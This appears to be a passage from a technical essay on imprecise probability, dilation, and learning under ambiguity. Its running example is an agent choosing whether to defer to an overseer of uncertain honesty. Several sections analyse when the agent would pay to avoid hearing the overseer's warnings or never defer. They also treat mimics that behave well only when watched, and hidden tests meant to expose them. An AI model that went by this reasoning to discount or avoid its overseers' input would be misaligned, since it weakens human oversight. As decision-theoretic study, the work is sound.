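The proof of the second theorem starts with a distribution that attains the lower probability of E and makes E and H negatively correlated. Because of the negative correlation, conditioning on H reduces this distribution's probability for E. The result is below the old lower probability, so the new lower probability is too. The upper probability rises by the same argument, applied to a distribution that attains the upper probability and makes E and H positively correlated.

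The overseer's report meets this sufficient condition. Every distribution gives safety a probability of 0.8, so each attains both the lower and the upper probability. A "safe" report is negatively correlated with actual safety when r is below 0.5 and positively correlated when r is above 0.5. The signs are reversed for an "unsafe" report. At r = 0.5 the report is independent of safety, as the third theorem requires of some distribution in the set.

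Pedersen and Wheeler proposed to close the gap between the necessary conditions and the sufficient one with a condition on all the distributions that come near the lower or upper conditional probability, not only those that attain it. Nielsen and Stewart (2021), in *Counterexamples to Some Characterizations of Dilation*, dispute some of their results of this kind, so an exact characterisation is less secure than the theorems above. Dilation still certainly cannot occur if E and H are independent under every distribution in the set, because conditioning on H does not change the probability of E under any of them.

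### When the agent would pay not to hear the report

I. J. Good showed in 1967 that an agent that maximises expected utility never expects to lose by looking at free information before it decides. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, point out that dilation conflicts with this result.

The conflict appears when the agent must choose between the action, worth 1 if safe and 0 if not, and a fallback worth 0.7 for certain. Without the report, the action has a lower expectation of 0.8, so the agent carries it out. A report of "safe" reduces the lower expectation to 0.63, and a report of "unsafe" reduces it to 0.31. Both are below 0.7, so the agent takes the fallback either way. An agent that foresees this would sacrifice up to 0.1 to avoid hearing the report.

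No agent with a single distribution from the set would make such a payment. A precise Bayesian with r = 0.9 would follow the report and expect 0.90. One with r = 0.3 would act against it and expect 0.83, and one with r = 0.5 would ignore it and expect 0.8, as before. The loss comes from applying the maximin rule after the report, when the worst-case distribution depends on the message.

How much the agent loses by listening depends on the fallback. In the main example, acting alone was worth 0.6. With a fallback of 0.6, the agent carries out the action after "safe" and takes the fallback after "unsafe". This has expected value 0.8r + 0.6(0.8 − 0.6r) = 0.48 + 0.44r, which is only 0.61 when r = 0.3. The agent would therefore sacrifice up to 0.19 in expected value to avoid listening. The table gives the general pattern for a fallback worth c.

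| Value of the fallback, c | What the agent does after the report | Most it would pay not to hear it |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.31 | Acts after either report | 0 |
| 0.31 to 0.63 | Acts after "safe", takes the fallback after "unsafe" | 0.56 − 0.62c |
| 0.63 to 0.80 | Takes the fallback after either report | 0.80 − c |
| Above 0.80 | Takes the fallback, as it would have done anyway | 0 |

These figures assume that the agent cannot commit in advance to a plan. If it could commit to carrying out the action whatever it heard, the report would not make it worse off. Applying the maximin rule to whole plans, which also solved Elga's problem of the two bets, would therefore remove the agent's reason to pay to avoid the report. But the agent would then have to carry out the action even after a warning, when its updated beliefs favoured the fallback.

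### Doubt about the message and doubt about the overseer

The overseer's report dilates the agent's opinion about whether the action is safe, but not its opinion about whether the overseer is truthful. Before the report, the agent's probability that it will be true ranges from 0.3 to 0.9. After "safe", the report is true exactly when the action is safe, so the interval for its truth becomes 0.63 to 0.97. After "unsafe", that interval becomes 0.10 to 0.69. Neither contains the original interval, as dilation would require.

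The uncertainty about safety nevertheless comes from the uncertainty about the overseer, and the agent can reduce both by checking old reports against what happened. Suppose an overseer is either reliable, with reports that are true with probability 0.9, or unreliable, with reports that are true with probability 0.3. The agent's credal set contains every starting probability from 0.01 to 0.99 that the overseer is reliable. Each report that turns out true multiplies the odds that the overseer is reliable by three, and each that turns out false divides them by seven, so one false report nearly cancels two true ones.

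The table assumes that every past report was true. The last column gives the lower expectation of hearing the next report and then choosing, with a fallback worth 0.6. Without the report, the agent can expect 0.80.

| Past reports, all true | Probability that the next report is true | Safety after "safe" | Safety after "unsafe" | Worst-case value of listening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 to 0.89 | 0.64 to 0.97 | 0.32 to 0.90 | 0.61 |
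| 2 | 0.35 to 0.90 | 0.68 to 0.97 | 0.31 to 0.88 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.57 to 0.90 | 0.84 to 0.97 | 0.31 to 0.75 | 0.73 |
| 6 | 0.83 to 0.90 | 0.95 to 0.97 | 0.31 to 0.45 | 0.84 |

After four confirmed reports, dilation has stopped because every distribution gives the next report a better than even chance of being true. But the agent would still pay to avoid hearing that report. After a warning, its lowest probability of safety comes from a distribution that treats the overseer as very reliable, while its lowest expected value for listening comes from one that treats the overseer as barely better than chance. Listening becomes worthwhile only when the lower probability of a true report passes about 0.73, which takes six confirmed reports.

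Belief inertia limits this remedy, because dilation never stops if the starting probability that the overseer is reliable can be arbitrarily close to 0. The possibility that the overseer would lie only when the stakes were high also limits it.

The overseer's reports are weaker evidence of its reliability when the agent never checks them against outcomes, and they can mislead the agent. Because the agent already believes that most actions are safe, it expects a reliable overseer to report "safe" 74 per cent of the time and an unreliable one 38 per cent of the time. A "safe" report therefore nearly doubles the odds that the overseer is reliable, and an "unsafe" report cuts them by more than half. Without checking outcomes, the agent trusts the overseer more for agreeing with it and less for giving honest warnings.

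### The dispute over whether dilation is a defect

The philosopher Roger White treats dilation as a decisive objection to imprecise probabilities. His argument uses a fair coin and a second coin of unknown bias. Someone tosses both and announces only whether the results match. For an agent whose credal set covers every bias of the second coin, either announcement widens the probability that the fair coin landed heads from one half to almost the whole interval from 0 to 1. White finds this absurd, since matching a coin the agent knows nothing about should be no evidence of how the fair one landed. James Joyce replies that the announcement is still highly relevant, and that defenders of imprecise probability have no justification for treating it as independent of the fair coin.

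The overseer's report has the same structure. Whether the action is safe corresponds to the fair coin, and whether the report is true corresponds to the mystery coin. The overseer reports "safe" when the two match, either because the action is safe and the report is true or because the action is unsafe and the report is false. The example stipulated that the report's truth was independent of safety, but the report itself is independent of safety only at r = 0.5.

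Pedersen and Wheeler argue that both sides confuse different kinds of independence, which are equivalent for a precise Bayesian but not for an agent with a credal set. Complete stochastic independence requires that P(E and F) = P(E)P(F) under every distribution in the set. Epistemic irrelevance requires only that learning whether F occurred leaves the lower and upper probabilities of E unchanged. F can be irrelevant to E even if E is relevant to F, and two events that are irrelevant to each other need not be completely independent.

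Pedersen and Wheeler use this distinction to separate two kinds of dilation. Dilation is proper if the credal set correctly represents what the agent knows about how the events are related. It is improper if the agent knows that one event is irrelevant to another but has left this knowledge out of its set. An agent in that position should rebuild the set so that the irrelevance holds, which prevents the loss of precision. They show that such a model can accommodate both White's intuition about the fair coin and Joyce's claim of dependence. They offer it mainly to prove that imprecise models are this flexible, and less to defend it as the correct model of the coins.

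The distinction matters for an overseer, as a change to the example shows. Suppose the agent knows that the overseer has no information about the action and reports "safe" with some unknown probability q, whether or not the action is safe. Safe and unsafe actions then get a "safe" report equally often, so the probability of safety stays at 0.8 for every q. If the agent instead modelled this overseer as one whose reports were true with a probability between 0.3 and 0.9, its probability of safety would dilate improperly. In the original example, as far as the agent knows, the overseer may be informed, and may be honest or deceptive, so the dilation is proper by Pedersen and Wheeler's standard.

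Bradley and Steele, in *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation*, consider avoiding the widening by changing the updating rule or by limiting which credal sets count as reasonable. Both approaches have drawbacks in the overseer's case. The philosopher Henry Kyburg, for instance, favoured always using the most precise estimate available, which here means staying at 0.8 and disregarding the report. If the overseer is right nine times out of ten, an action it warns against has only a 0.31 chance of being safe, but an agent following Kyburg's rule will still carry it out. Other rules, such as Dempster's, still use the evidence but change how the set responds to it.

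The agent could limit the credal set by requiring r to be at least one half. A "safe" report would then give an interval from 0.8 to 0.97 and an "unsafe" report one from 0.31 to 0.8, so neither report would cause dilation. But the agent would be assuming that the overseer is not a systematic liar, which is part of what it wanted to find out. The report would still not be worth hearing, because with a fallback of 0.6, the worst-case value of listening would be 0.70, below the 0.80 available without the report.

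Another response is to deny that dilation leaves the agent worse informed. In *Dilation and Informativeness* (2022), Bradley tries several measures of how informative a credal set is and concludes that the objection fails on any close reading. One of these measures is Shannon entropy, which expresses uncertainty in bits. In the overseer example, every distribution starts with an entropy of 0.72 bits about safety. The expected entropy after the report is 0.36 bits under the distribution with r = 0.9 and 0.65 bits under the one with r = 0.3. Only at r = 0.5 is there no expected reduction. The agent also learns from a "safe" report that the action is safe if and only if the overseer told the truth, and the width of the interval for safety does not reflect that gain.

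This answers the complaint about information better than the complaint about decisions. A maximin agent chooses by the lower end of the interval, so hearing a message can still leave it worse off, even when the message is an improvement by every measure of information.

### Short-run widening and long-run agreement

Bayesians often defend their reliance on subjective priors by pointing out that opinions merge. In 1962, Blackwell and Dubins proved that, under a few assumptions, agents with different priors who see the same evidence will almost surely agree in the limit. Schervish and Seidenfeld later extended the result to certain convex sets of distributions. Some writers have described dilation as the opposite of merging.

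Stewart and Nielsen (2022), in *Distention for Sets of Probabilities*, distinguish dilation from growing disagreement in Blackwell and Dubins's sense. Blackwell and Dubins measured disagreement by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions give to the same event, whereas dilation concerns one chosen event. Stewart and Nielsen call it distention when the greatest total variation distance within a credal set increases whichever observation the agent makes. They prove that neither dilation nor distention implies the other.

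Their example of dilation without distention is a version of the matching coins with two distributions, both of which initially give a match a probability of 0.5. Learning how the fair coin landed changes that probability to 0.1 under one distribution and 0.9 under the other, but the total variation distance between them stays at 0.8. In their example of distention without dilation, the distance grows from 0.10 to either 0.17 or 0.11, depending on the observation, although no partition dilates any event.

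In the overseer example, the report even brings the distributions closer together while it dilates the probability of safety. Each distribution covers four possibilities, since the action can be safe or unsafe and the report true or false. The greatest distance between any two distributions is 0.60 before the report, 0.34 after "safe" and just under 0.60 after "unsafe". Before the report, the distributions agree about safety and disagree about honesty. After "safe", the action is safe exactly when the report is true, and after "unsafe", exactly when it is false. The distributions then disagree about both safety and honesty, but they disagree less overall.

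So dilation on one report doesn't rule out eventual agreement, but agreement isn't guaranteed. In *Divisive conditioning* (1997), Timothy Herron, Seidenfeld and Wasserman show that dilation can also persist asymptotically in certain models that use sets of priors, and they work out its rate. Disagreement can easily persist when the agent cannot check the overseer's reports. Suppose the overseer reports ten times on the same action, each report is independently true with probability r, and seven reports are "safe" and three are "unsafe". The distribution with r = 0.7 now gives safety a probability of 0.99, while the one with r = 0.3 gives it 0.12.

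More reports in the same proportion would push these two numbers towards 1 and 0. Both distributions would come to predict that 70 per cent of future reports will be "safe", one because the action is safe and the overseer mostly honest, the other because the action is unsafe and the overseer mostly deceptive. Blackwell and Dubins's theorem does not rule this out, because it assumes that the agents agree about which events have probability zero, and these distributions differ on which long-run patterns of reports a safe action could produce. Observing once whether the action was safe would settle the question, which further messages cannot do.

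### Distrust without imprecision

An agent can distrust what it hears without having imprecise beliefs. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, study an agent that someone has told how a signal is generated but that suspects the description is wrong. They call the described process σ. The agent gives it a weight τ, its degree of trust, and assigns the remaining 1 − τ to an alternative process ρ. It then applies Bayes' rule as if the signal came from the mixture

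τσ + (1 − τ)ρ.

The argument for this model starts from axioms that together characterise Bayesian updating on σ. One of them, Homogeneity, requires that making a signal rarer not change the agent's conclusion if the signal's relative likelihoods across states stay the same. Noor and Yang interpret this axiom as complete trust. They prove that any agent that satisfies the other axioms must update by the mixture formula for some τ above 0 and some ρ.

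The motivating case is a text message asking for money. A request from a relative or a distant acquaintance might be twice as likely if the sender really needs help. But real requests from the acquaintance are very rare, so one of their messages is much more likely to be a scam. If the recipient starts with even odds that the sender needs help and a 1 per cent suspicion of a scammer who always asks for money, a relative's message raises the probability of need to 0.66. If the chance of a real request from the acquaintance is 2 in 10,000 when they need help and 1 in 10,000 when they don't, their message leaves the probability of need at 0.50. The recipient reasons as a Bayesian in both cases, although an observer who took the messages at face value would think otherwise.

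Trust rises after a signal that was more probable under σ than under ρ, and falls after one that was less probable. One of Noor and Yang's examples is a strategic sender who always sends the favourable signal. In the overseer's case, σ could be a process that gives true reports with probability 0.9, and ρ an overseer who wants every action approved and always reports "safe". With τ = 0.5, a "safe" report raises the probability of safety from 0.8 only to 0.87 and lowers trust to 0.43. An "unsafe" report lowers the probability of safety to 0.31 and raises trust to 1, because the strategic overseer would never send it.

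This agent benefits from listening. With a fallback of 0.6, it expects 0.84 with the report and 0.80 without it. By Good's theorem, the same would hold if ρ were the overseer whose reports are true only 30 per cent of the time. The agent would then average the two processes, treat each report as true with probability 0.6, and at worst ignore it. Noor and Yang's model thus keeps a single probability at every stage, but the agent must be able to say how much it trusts the overseer.

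An imprecise agent that cannot say this will not always suffer dilation. Suppose its credal set includes every τ above 0 and up to 1, and the only alternative is an overseer who always reports "safe". A "safe" report then gives an interval from 0.80 to 0.97, and an "unsafe" report gives exactly 0.31. The worst-case value of listening never falls below 0.80, so the agent has no reason to pay to avoid the report, even though its trust could be arbitrarily close to zero. An overseer who always reports "safe" can make that report worthless, but both reports can widen the interval only if the overseer might systematically reverse the truth.

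## Models of long-run learning: suspicion that fades and suspicion that stays

Economists have modelled how ambiguity changes when an agent observes the same source repeatedly. In these models, the agent can usually learn whatever stays constant in the source. But it may never resolve its ambiguity about features that change between observations in ways it has no theory of.

### One urn, many draws

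In 2002 the economist Massimo Marinacci studied an agent that repeatedly draws a ball from an urn of unknown composition and puts it back. The agent has a set of priors over the possible compositions and conditions each one separately on the draws. If every prior gives the true composition a positive probability, all the posteriors converge on it and the ambiguity disappears. *Learning from ambiguous and misspecified models* (Marinacci and Massari, 2019) restates this result and extends it to agents whose models do not include the true one.

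They assume that the list is finite, that every prior gives each model a positive probability, and that the set of priors is compact, which here keeps these probabilities from getting arbitrarily close to 0. A range of 0.1 to 0.9 for the probability of benevolence satisfies these assumptions. The full range from 0 to 1 does not, with or without its endpoints, so the result does not contradict belief inertia. Under these assumptions, ambiguity disappears whenever the data single out one model as the most accurate, meaning that every other model's likelihood becomes negligible compared with its own.

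The most accurate model need not be true. Suppose an agent believes that either one third or two thirds of the balls in an urn are white, when the real share is three fifths. All its priors converge on two thirds. But if the draws alternate between white and red, the two models are tied after every even number of draws. A prior that weights them equally then gives white a probability of 1/2, while one that puts 3/4 on the two-thirds model gives it 7/12, and the priors never converge.

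In the overseer problem, one model describes a benevolent overseer whose acts look good 80 per cent of the time, and the other describes an ill-disposed overseer whose acts look good 40 per cent of the time. The two models fit the long-run evidence equally well if the real figure is about 61 per cent. If the real figure is 65 per cent, neither model is correct, but beliefs starting from any prior between 0.1 and 0.9 still converge on certainty that the overseer is benevolent. The disappearance of ambiguity therefore shows only that beliefs that started from different priors now agree.

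Exact ties are rare when the list is finite and all draws are independent, but Marinacci and Massari are cautious about concluding that ambiguity usually fades in practice. For example, investors have large amounts of data on stock returns, but no test has settled which model of those returns is best.

### Urns that change between draws

Epstein and Schneider (2007), in *Learning Under Ambiguity*, compare three situations involving urns of five black or white balls. In each situation, the hidden toss of a fair coin determines the colour of one ball, which they call the coin ball.

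- **The risky urn** contains two black balls, two white balls and the coin ball.
- **The fixed urn** contains the coin ball and four others, of which at least one is black and at least one is white. The agent knows nothing more about them, but every draw comes from this urn.
- **The refilled urns** fit the same description as the fixed urn, except that a new administrator replaces the four other balls before every draw, without knowing what earlier administrators did. The coin ball keeps its colour throughout.

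The table gives the lower probability that the next ball is black, for an agent that considers every permitted composition possible.

| Draws seen | Risky urn | Fixed urn | Refilled urns |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| One black ball | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Very many, 60 per cent black | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Before any draws, the fixed urn and the refilled urns look the same to the agent. After one black draw, the agent treats them slightly differently, because the draw is better evidence about an urn whose contents stay the same. In the long run, the agent acts as if it knew the fixed urn's composition, but it remains wary of the refilled urns.

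Epstein and Schneider represent this with a set of priors and a set of likelihoods. The priors are over a parameter θ, which stands for the features that stay constant, and the likelihoods describe the ways θ might be connected to the next signal. For the refilled urns, θ is the colour of the coin ball. The agent has a single prior, which gives black and white probability 1/2 each, but many likelihoods. If the coin ball is black, the chance of a black draw lies anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8, and if it is white, anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6. Any likelihood in the set could apply to the next draw, whatever happened before, so even an agent that is certain the coin ball is black has a lower probability of 0.4 for a black draw.

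A single overseer with a settled character resembles the fixed urn. An office with a standing policy and a rotating staff is more like the refilled urns, with the policy as the coin ball. If black stands for good faith, an agent that has become certain of the good policy still values deferring to the next official at 0.4 in the worst case. It can get 0.6 by acting alone, so it never defers. The comparison holds only if the agent knows nothing about how the office chooses its officials.

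Epstein and Seo (2014) give a more general version in *De Finetti meets Ellsberg*. Suppose a share λ of the balls is the same in every urn and a fraction θ of these are red, while the rest vary in a way nobody understands. The chance of drawing red then lies between λθ and λθ + 1 − λ. In the office, λ could be the share of cases that permanent staff handle, and θ the share of those cases they handle in good faith. The agent defers only if λθ, the worst-case value, is above 0.6. If permanent staff handle 70 per cent of cases and act in good faith in 80 per cent of them, λθ is 0.56, so even an agent that knows both figures exactly does not defer. If they handle 80 per cent of cases, λθ is 0.64 and the agent defers. If λ is 0.6 or lower, no record of good faith is enough, and only a change in how the office works could help.

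In one of Epstein and Seo's examples, a government must decide whether to build a small airport or a large one. The better choice depends on which airlines enter each market. When a market has more than one possible equilibrium, the government does not know what determines which one occurs. It can learn about the airlines' costs and profits from more data, but not about how the equilibrium is selected, because it has no theory of selection to test.

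This lasting ignorance is an assumption of the models. Epstein and Schneider acknowledge that their agent decides at the start which features to learn about and which to treat as unlearnable. An agent that assumed all officials came from one pool could learn the pool's average and might come to defer. Epstein and Schneider also do not derive their particular model of learning from axioms. They defend it as more plausible than the standard Bayesian alternative, in which the agent is sure from the beginning that every urn is the same. If an office really does change its staff at random, the Bayesian's assumption could be right, and the wary agent would miss the benefit of deferring.

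### Discarding theories that fit badly

If the urns change, the agent can also interpret its past draws in many ways. Epstein and Schneider call a prior together with a sequence of likelihoods, one for each past signal, a theory. After each signal, the agent calculates how probable every theory made the whole record. It keeps a theory only if

probability of the record under the theory ≥ α × highest probability of the record under any theory,

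where α is a fixed number above 0 and no greater than 1. The agent then conditions the theories it has kept by Bayes' rule. This is likelihood-threshold updating. A very small α keeps almost everything, as member-by-member conditioning does, whereas α = 1 keeps only the theories that fit best. The agent repeats the test on all its original theories after every signal, so one that it has discarded can return.

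Epstein and Schneider illustrate the rule with the refilled urns. After five draws, three of them black, an agent with α = 0.1 assigns a probability interval of 0.4 to 0.8 to the coin ball (not the next ball drawn) being black. More evidence does not always narrow the interval at once. With α = 0.001, it is wider after twenty draws than after five, because a longer record allows more interpretations that still pass the test. A white ball after a run of black ones can also widen it.

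Their convergence theorem applies when θ has finitely many possible values. It has four conditions:

- The frequency of each signal converges in the long run.
- One value of θ, called θ*, fits these frequencies better than any other when the agent pairs each signal with the likelihood that makes it most probable.
- At least one prior gives θ* a positive probability.
- There is a positive number κ such that every prior gives θ* either a probability of 0 or one of at least κ.

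Every posterior that passes the test then converges on θ*. The remaining imprecision comes from the set of likelihoods for θ*, so the agent in the urn example ends up with a probability range of 0.4 to 0.8 for the next draw.

But θ* is only the best-fitting value, and it can be wrong. Suppose the coin ball is white and every administrator happens to put in three black balls. Then 60 per cent of draws are black, and the theorem implies that the agent becomes certain the coin ball is black. After five draws with three black, the theory that every urn had three black balls besides the coin ball has about 17 per cent of the best theory's likelihood. After ten draws with six black, it has 3 per cent, and an agent with α = 0.1 discards it. A badly run office whose officials always behave as well as its policy allows could mislead an agent in the same way. Without the threshold, the agent would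 never rule out either policy, so it would avoid this mistake but also never learn.

Epstein and Schneider's application to investment shows both kinds of uncertainty in one formula. An investor who has observed stock returns for t months, with average r and standard deviation σ, considers possible any mean return within

λ̄ + σ√(−2 log α) / √t

of r. Here λ̄ is the most that poorly understood factors could add or subtract in any month. The second term shrinks as data accumulate, but λ̄ does not.

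The same formula gives a rough answer for an overseer whose good faith the agent can see. Suppose the overseer acts in good faith 80 per cent of the time, which makes the standard deviation 0.4, and α is 0.01. If nothing about the overseer varies, the lower end of the range passes 0.6 after 37 acts. If unexplained variation could lower the chance of good faith by 0.1, this takes 148 acts. If it could lower the chance by 0.2, the lower end never passes 0.6, so the agent never defers.

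### The threshold applied to one overseer

Suppose the agent in the basic overseer problem has only two theories, a benevolent one that gives probability 1 to the overseer being benevolent and a hostile one that gives it probability 0. Member-by-member conditioning would keep both for ever, but here the agent discards a theory once its likelihood relative to the other's falls below α = 0.01. Each good act halves the hostile theory's relative likelihood, which is 1/64 after six good acts and 1/128 after seven. The agent therefore discards the hostile theory at the seventh good act, and the worst-case value of deferring rises from 0 to 1.

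The rule also works if the agent's initial set of priors includes every probability of benevolence from 0 to 1. The record is p + (1 − p)/2ⁿ times as probable under a prior of p as under certainty of benevolence, so the most suspicious priors eventually fail the test. The table gives the lower probability of benevolence.

| Good acts seen | Two certain theories, α = 0.01 | All priors from 0 to 1, α = 0.01 | All priors from 0 to 1, no threshold |
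|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.22 | 0 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.61 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.90 | 0 |

The agent with all priors defers after eight good acts. Its set includes priors arbitrarily close to 0, which violates the theorem's last condition, so the condition is not necessary here.

The threshold also helps in the harder case that Piatti and his co-authors studied, where motives are hidden and conditioning alone never raises the lower probability of good faith above 0. Under the imprecise Dirichlet model with s = 2 and α = 0.01, the agent defers after eleven acts that look good.

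One answer to Vallinder's objection that such tests go beyond the evidence is that the agent can limit how often it discards a true theory. Suppose the overseer is hostile. The benevolent theory's likelihood divided by the hostile theory's then has an expected value of 1 at every stage. A standard result about such ratios implies that the probability of this one ever reaching 100 is at most 1 in 100. So with two fixed theories and α = 0.01, a hostile overseer has at most a 1 per cent chance of passing the test by luck, however long the agent watches. The guarantee does not extend to the refilled urns, where the agent chooses the best-fitting likelihoods after seeing the draws and can discard a true theory with probability 1.

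The exact threshold matters little in the two-theory case. With α = 0.1 the agent defers after four good acts, and with α = 0.001 after ten. But a single bad act can undo the agent's trust. A bad act is three times as likely from an ill-disposed overseer, so one bad act after seven good ones raises the hostile theory's likelihood to 3/128 of the benevolent theory's. This is above the threshold of 0.01, so the agent readmits the hostile theory and the worst-case value of deferring drops back to 0. Two more good acts remove the theory again.

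### The mimic

All these results depend on the two kinds of overseer behaving differently. An overseer that mimics the benevolent one has the same likelihood after every record, so no threshold can remove it, not even α = 1. In the terms of Epstein and Schneider's theorem, no single value of θ fits best. If the mimic and the benevolent overseer are the only two possibilities, the agent keeps the range of probabilities it started with.

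A spotless record can count against an overseer if the agent takes strategic good conduct seriously. Suppose the agent also considers an impostor, an ill-disposed overseer that produces good acts 99 per cent of the time to win trust. With α = 0.01, the agent rules out the benevolent overseer after twenty-two good acts in a row, because some of that overseer's acts should have looked bad by then. After sixteen good acts and four bad ones, it would instead rule out the impostor.

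Marinacci and Massari give an example with the same structure as the mimic. An agent has two models of draws from a three-colour urn. Both give colour a a probability of 1/2, but one gives b and c probabilities of 3/8 and 1/8, and the other reverses them. In fact only a ever appears. If the agent's two priors put 0.3 and 0.7 on the first model, their probabilities for b are 0.2 and 0.3 and never change. In the overseer's case, a is an ordinary good act, and b and c are loyalty and betrayal when the agent defers. Both models give ordinary good acts the same probability, so an agent that sees only those acts gets no evidence for one model over the other.

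Marinacci and Massari also prove that ambiguity disappears in the long run under two conditions. The first is that, for at least one model, no rival's likelihood grows without limit relative to its own. The second is that the true process gives every outcome a positive probability after every history. All the models that fit equally well in the long run must then make the same predictions. This result helps with a mimic only if the agent keeps seeing situations in which the mimic would behave differently.

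One way to arrange this is to use tests that the overseer cannot recognise. Suppose a mimic behaves like a benevolent overseer when it knows that someone is watching, but produces good acts only 40 per cent of the time when it thinks nobody is. It will pass any test it recognises, but each good act in a hidden test favours benevolence two to one, and seven in a row remove the mimic at α = 0.01. If one occasion in twenty is a hidden test, this takes about 140 occasions, and the other 133 provide no evidence.

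Evidence about motives could also help distinguish a benevolent overseer from a mimic. Private records or the overseer's financial interests may be more probable under one theory than the other even when the overseer's conduct is equally probable under both. An act in which the overseer gives up more than it could gain from a later betrayal would help for the same reason, if the agent knows both amounts. The strength of such evidence depends on its likelihood ratio. If a mimic would have a clean private record half as often as a benevolent overseer, finding a clean record counts as much as a single good act did in the basic problem. The most direct evidence is what the overseer does when the agent defers, but an agent that refuses to defer never sees it.

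### Doubt that depends on how well the models fit

An overseer that behaves well 65 per cent of the time exposed a different weakness. The agent became certain of benevolence even though the conduct it saw was well below what it expected from a benevolent overseer. Lanzani, in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, studies an agent that takes such a mismatch as a reason for caution. It has a single prior over its models, which it updates by Bayes' rule, but it fears that all of them are wrong. It values an action as the average, over its models q, of

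min over p of { E_p[u] + R(p‖q)/λ }.

The alternative distribution p can be worse than q, but the relative entropy R(p‖q) imposes a penalty that grows as p moves away from q. λ measures the agent's concern. When λ is near 0, the penalty is so large that the agent maximises expected utility, and when λ is very large, the agent considers almost only the worst case.

In Lanzani's main case, this concern depends on the record. After t rounds, the agent sets λ to LLR/(ct), where c is a constant and LLR is the logarithm of how much better the record fits some distribution from a broad class of alternatives than it fits the agent's best model. An agent whose models fit well therefore becomes less cautious.

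A repeated version of the overseer problem shows the effect. In each round, the agent either defers or acts alone for a guaranteed utility of 0.6. Its only model is that the overseer acts well 80 per cent of the time, and it stops deferring when λ rises above about 1.9. The table compares an ordinary expected-utility agent with one that uses Lanzani's rule with c = 0.02.

| How often the overseer really acts well | Rounds in which the expected-utility agent defers | Its average payoff | Rounds in which Lanzani's agent defers | Its average payoff |
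|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 per cent | All | 0.80 | Nearly all | 0.80 |
| 65 per cent | All | 0.65 | 62 per cent | 0.63 |
| 50 per cent | All | 0.50 | 17 per cent | 0.58 |

The cautious agent alternates between deferring and acting alone when the overseer falls short of the model's predictions. Deferring produces outcomes that fit the model badly, which raises λ until the agent acts alone. The model perfectly predicts the results of acting alone, so the average misfit falls and the agent defers again. Lanzani uses the same mechanism to explain why central banks might alternate between cautious and aggressive monetary policies.

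Lanzani proves that with a small enough c, such an agent's long-run average payoff falls at most slightly below what it could guarantee against every possible outcome. If its models are nearly right, it also loses almost nothing beyond what an expected-utility agent might lose by failing to explore. Rules that are always much stricter or much more lenient than LLR/t cannot guarantee both results in every decision problem. A very lenient agent that settles on an action chooses it as if its best-fitting model were true. An agent whose concern grows much faster than LLR/t cannot settle on deferring in the repeated problem if the overseer's conduct differs even slightly from the agent's models. It would eventually have almost no trust in an overseer who acted well 79 per cent of the time instead of 80.

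Lanzani argues that Epstein and Schneider's agent, by contrast, cannot express the fear that all its models are wrong, and that no version of their model has both of these long-run properties. But Lanzani's model also makes strong assumptions. Its agent looks only one round ahead, and each action's outcome has a fixed distribution, so the overseer cannot change its behaviour over time. A mimic would also fit the agent's models perfectly until it defected, so the agent's concern that all its models are wrong would fall towards 0 just when the agent had most reason to keep it.

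### Suspicion by design, and sets that stop changing

Some economists want models in which ambiguity lasts even when an agent keeps drawing from a single urn, because experiments suggest that people's departures from expected utility do not disappear with more data. *Bayesian learning with multiple priors and non-vanishing ambiguity* (2016) describes an agent that keeps a prior if its expected log-likelihood is within γ of the highest any prior achieves. With a larger γ, the agent keeps more priors and more ambiguity remains in the limit.

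With a benevolent overseer, the hostile theory's log-likelihood falls behind by an average of 0.33 per act. Epstein and Schneider's rule applies a threshold to the whole record, so these shortfalls add up until the agent discards the theory. If the agent instead measures the margin per act, with γ above 0.33, it can keep the theory for ever. Whether the agent ever defers therefore depends on its tolerance for poor explanations.

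Caprio, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *When Do Credal Sets Stabilize?*, study when repeated updating leaves a credal set unchanged. They prove that if the outcome space is compact and small changes in a credal set produce only small changes in its update, then the update has at least one fixed point, a credal set that it maps to itself.

A fixed point, meaning a set of probabilities that updating leaves unchanged, need not represent knowledge. Suppose the agent in the basic overseer problem sees only good acts, each of which moves every probability p of benevolence to 2p/(1 + p). Certainty of benevolence is a fixed point, but so are certainty of ill will and the full range from 0 to 1. A set whose lowest probability is above 0 moves towards certainty of benevolence, while a set that includes 0 and anything higher moves towards the full range, whose stability is just belief inertia.

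Caprio and colleagues require the update to bring any two different credal sets closer together, to guarantee a unique fixed point that every set approaches. They claim that Bayesian updating does this under certain conditions, including that priors stay away from 0. The overseer problem appears to be a counterexample. A good act moves starting probabilities of 0.01 and 0.02 to about 0.020 and 0.039, which nearly doubles the distance between them and leaves their distance in log odds unchanged.

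Their main convergence result also assumes that the agent applies the same update in every round, as if it kept receiving the same evidence, which they admit seldom happens. They show that convergence also follows with changing evidence if every update reduces the distance between credal sets by at least a fixed proportion. They leave threshold rules to future work. Such rules can violate the continuity condition, because the credal set changes abruptly when a theory crosses the threshold, as it did at the seventh good act.

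## Rules for updating, and what the infra-Bayesian rule changes

An agent that conditions each distribution in its credal set separately can plan to defer to an overseer who behaves well, then refuse to defer after seeing the overseer behave well. This violates dynamic consistency, which requires that after any observation the agent still prefers the plan it judged best beforehand. A precise Bayesian is dynamically consistent in ordinary decision problems, where nobody predicts its choices, but a maximin agent often isn't. The infra-Bayesian rule restores consistency by making the agent consider what it would have received had it observed something else.

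### A plan to trust that the agent abandons

Suppose the agent has a precise model of the overseer, with a starting probability of 1/2 that the overseer is benevolent and the usual chances of a good act, 0.8 if it is and 0.4 if it isn't. The agent is only 90 per cent confident in this model, so its credal set contains every mixture 0.9π + 0.1Q, where π is the precise model and Q is any distribution over the overseer's character and conduct. The agent watches five acts, then chooses whether to defer or act alone.

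Before the agent has seen anything, a plan's lower expectation is 0.9 times its expected utility under π plus 0.1 times the lowest payoff it could yield. Acting alone whatever happens has a lower expectation of 0.6. The best plan is to defer if at least four of the five acts are good. Its expected utility under π is 0.721 and its lowest payoff is 0, so its lower expectation is 0.649.

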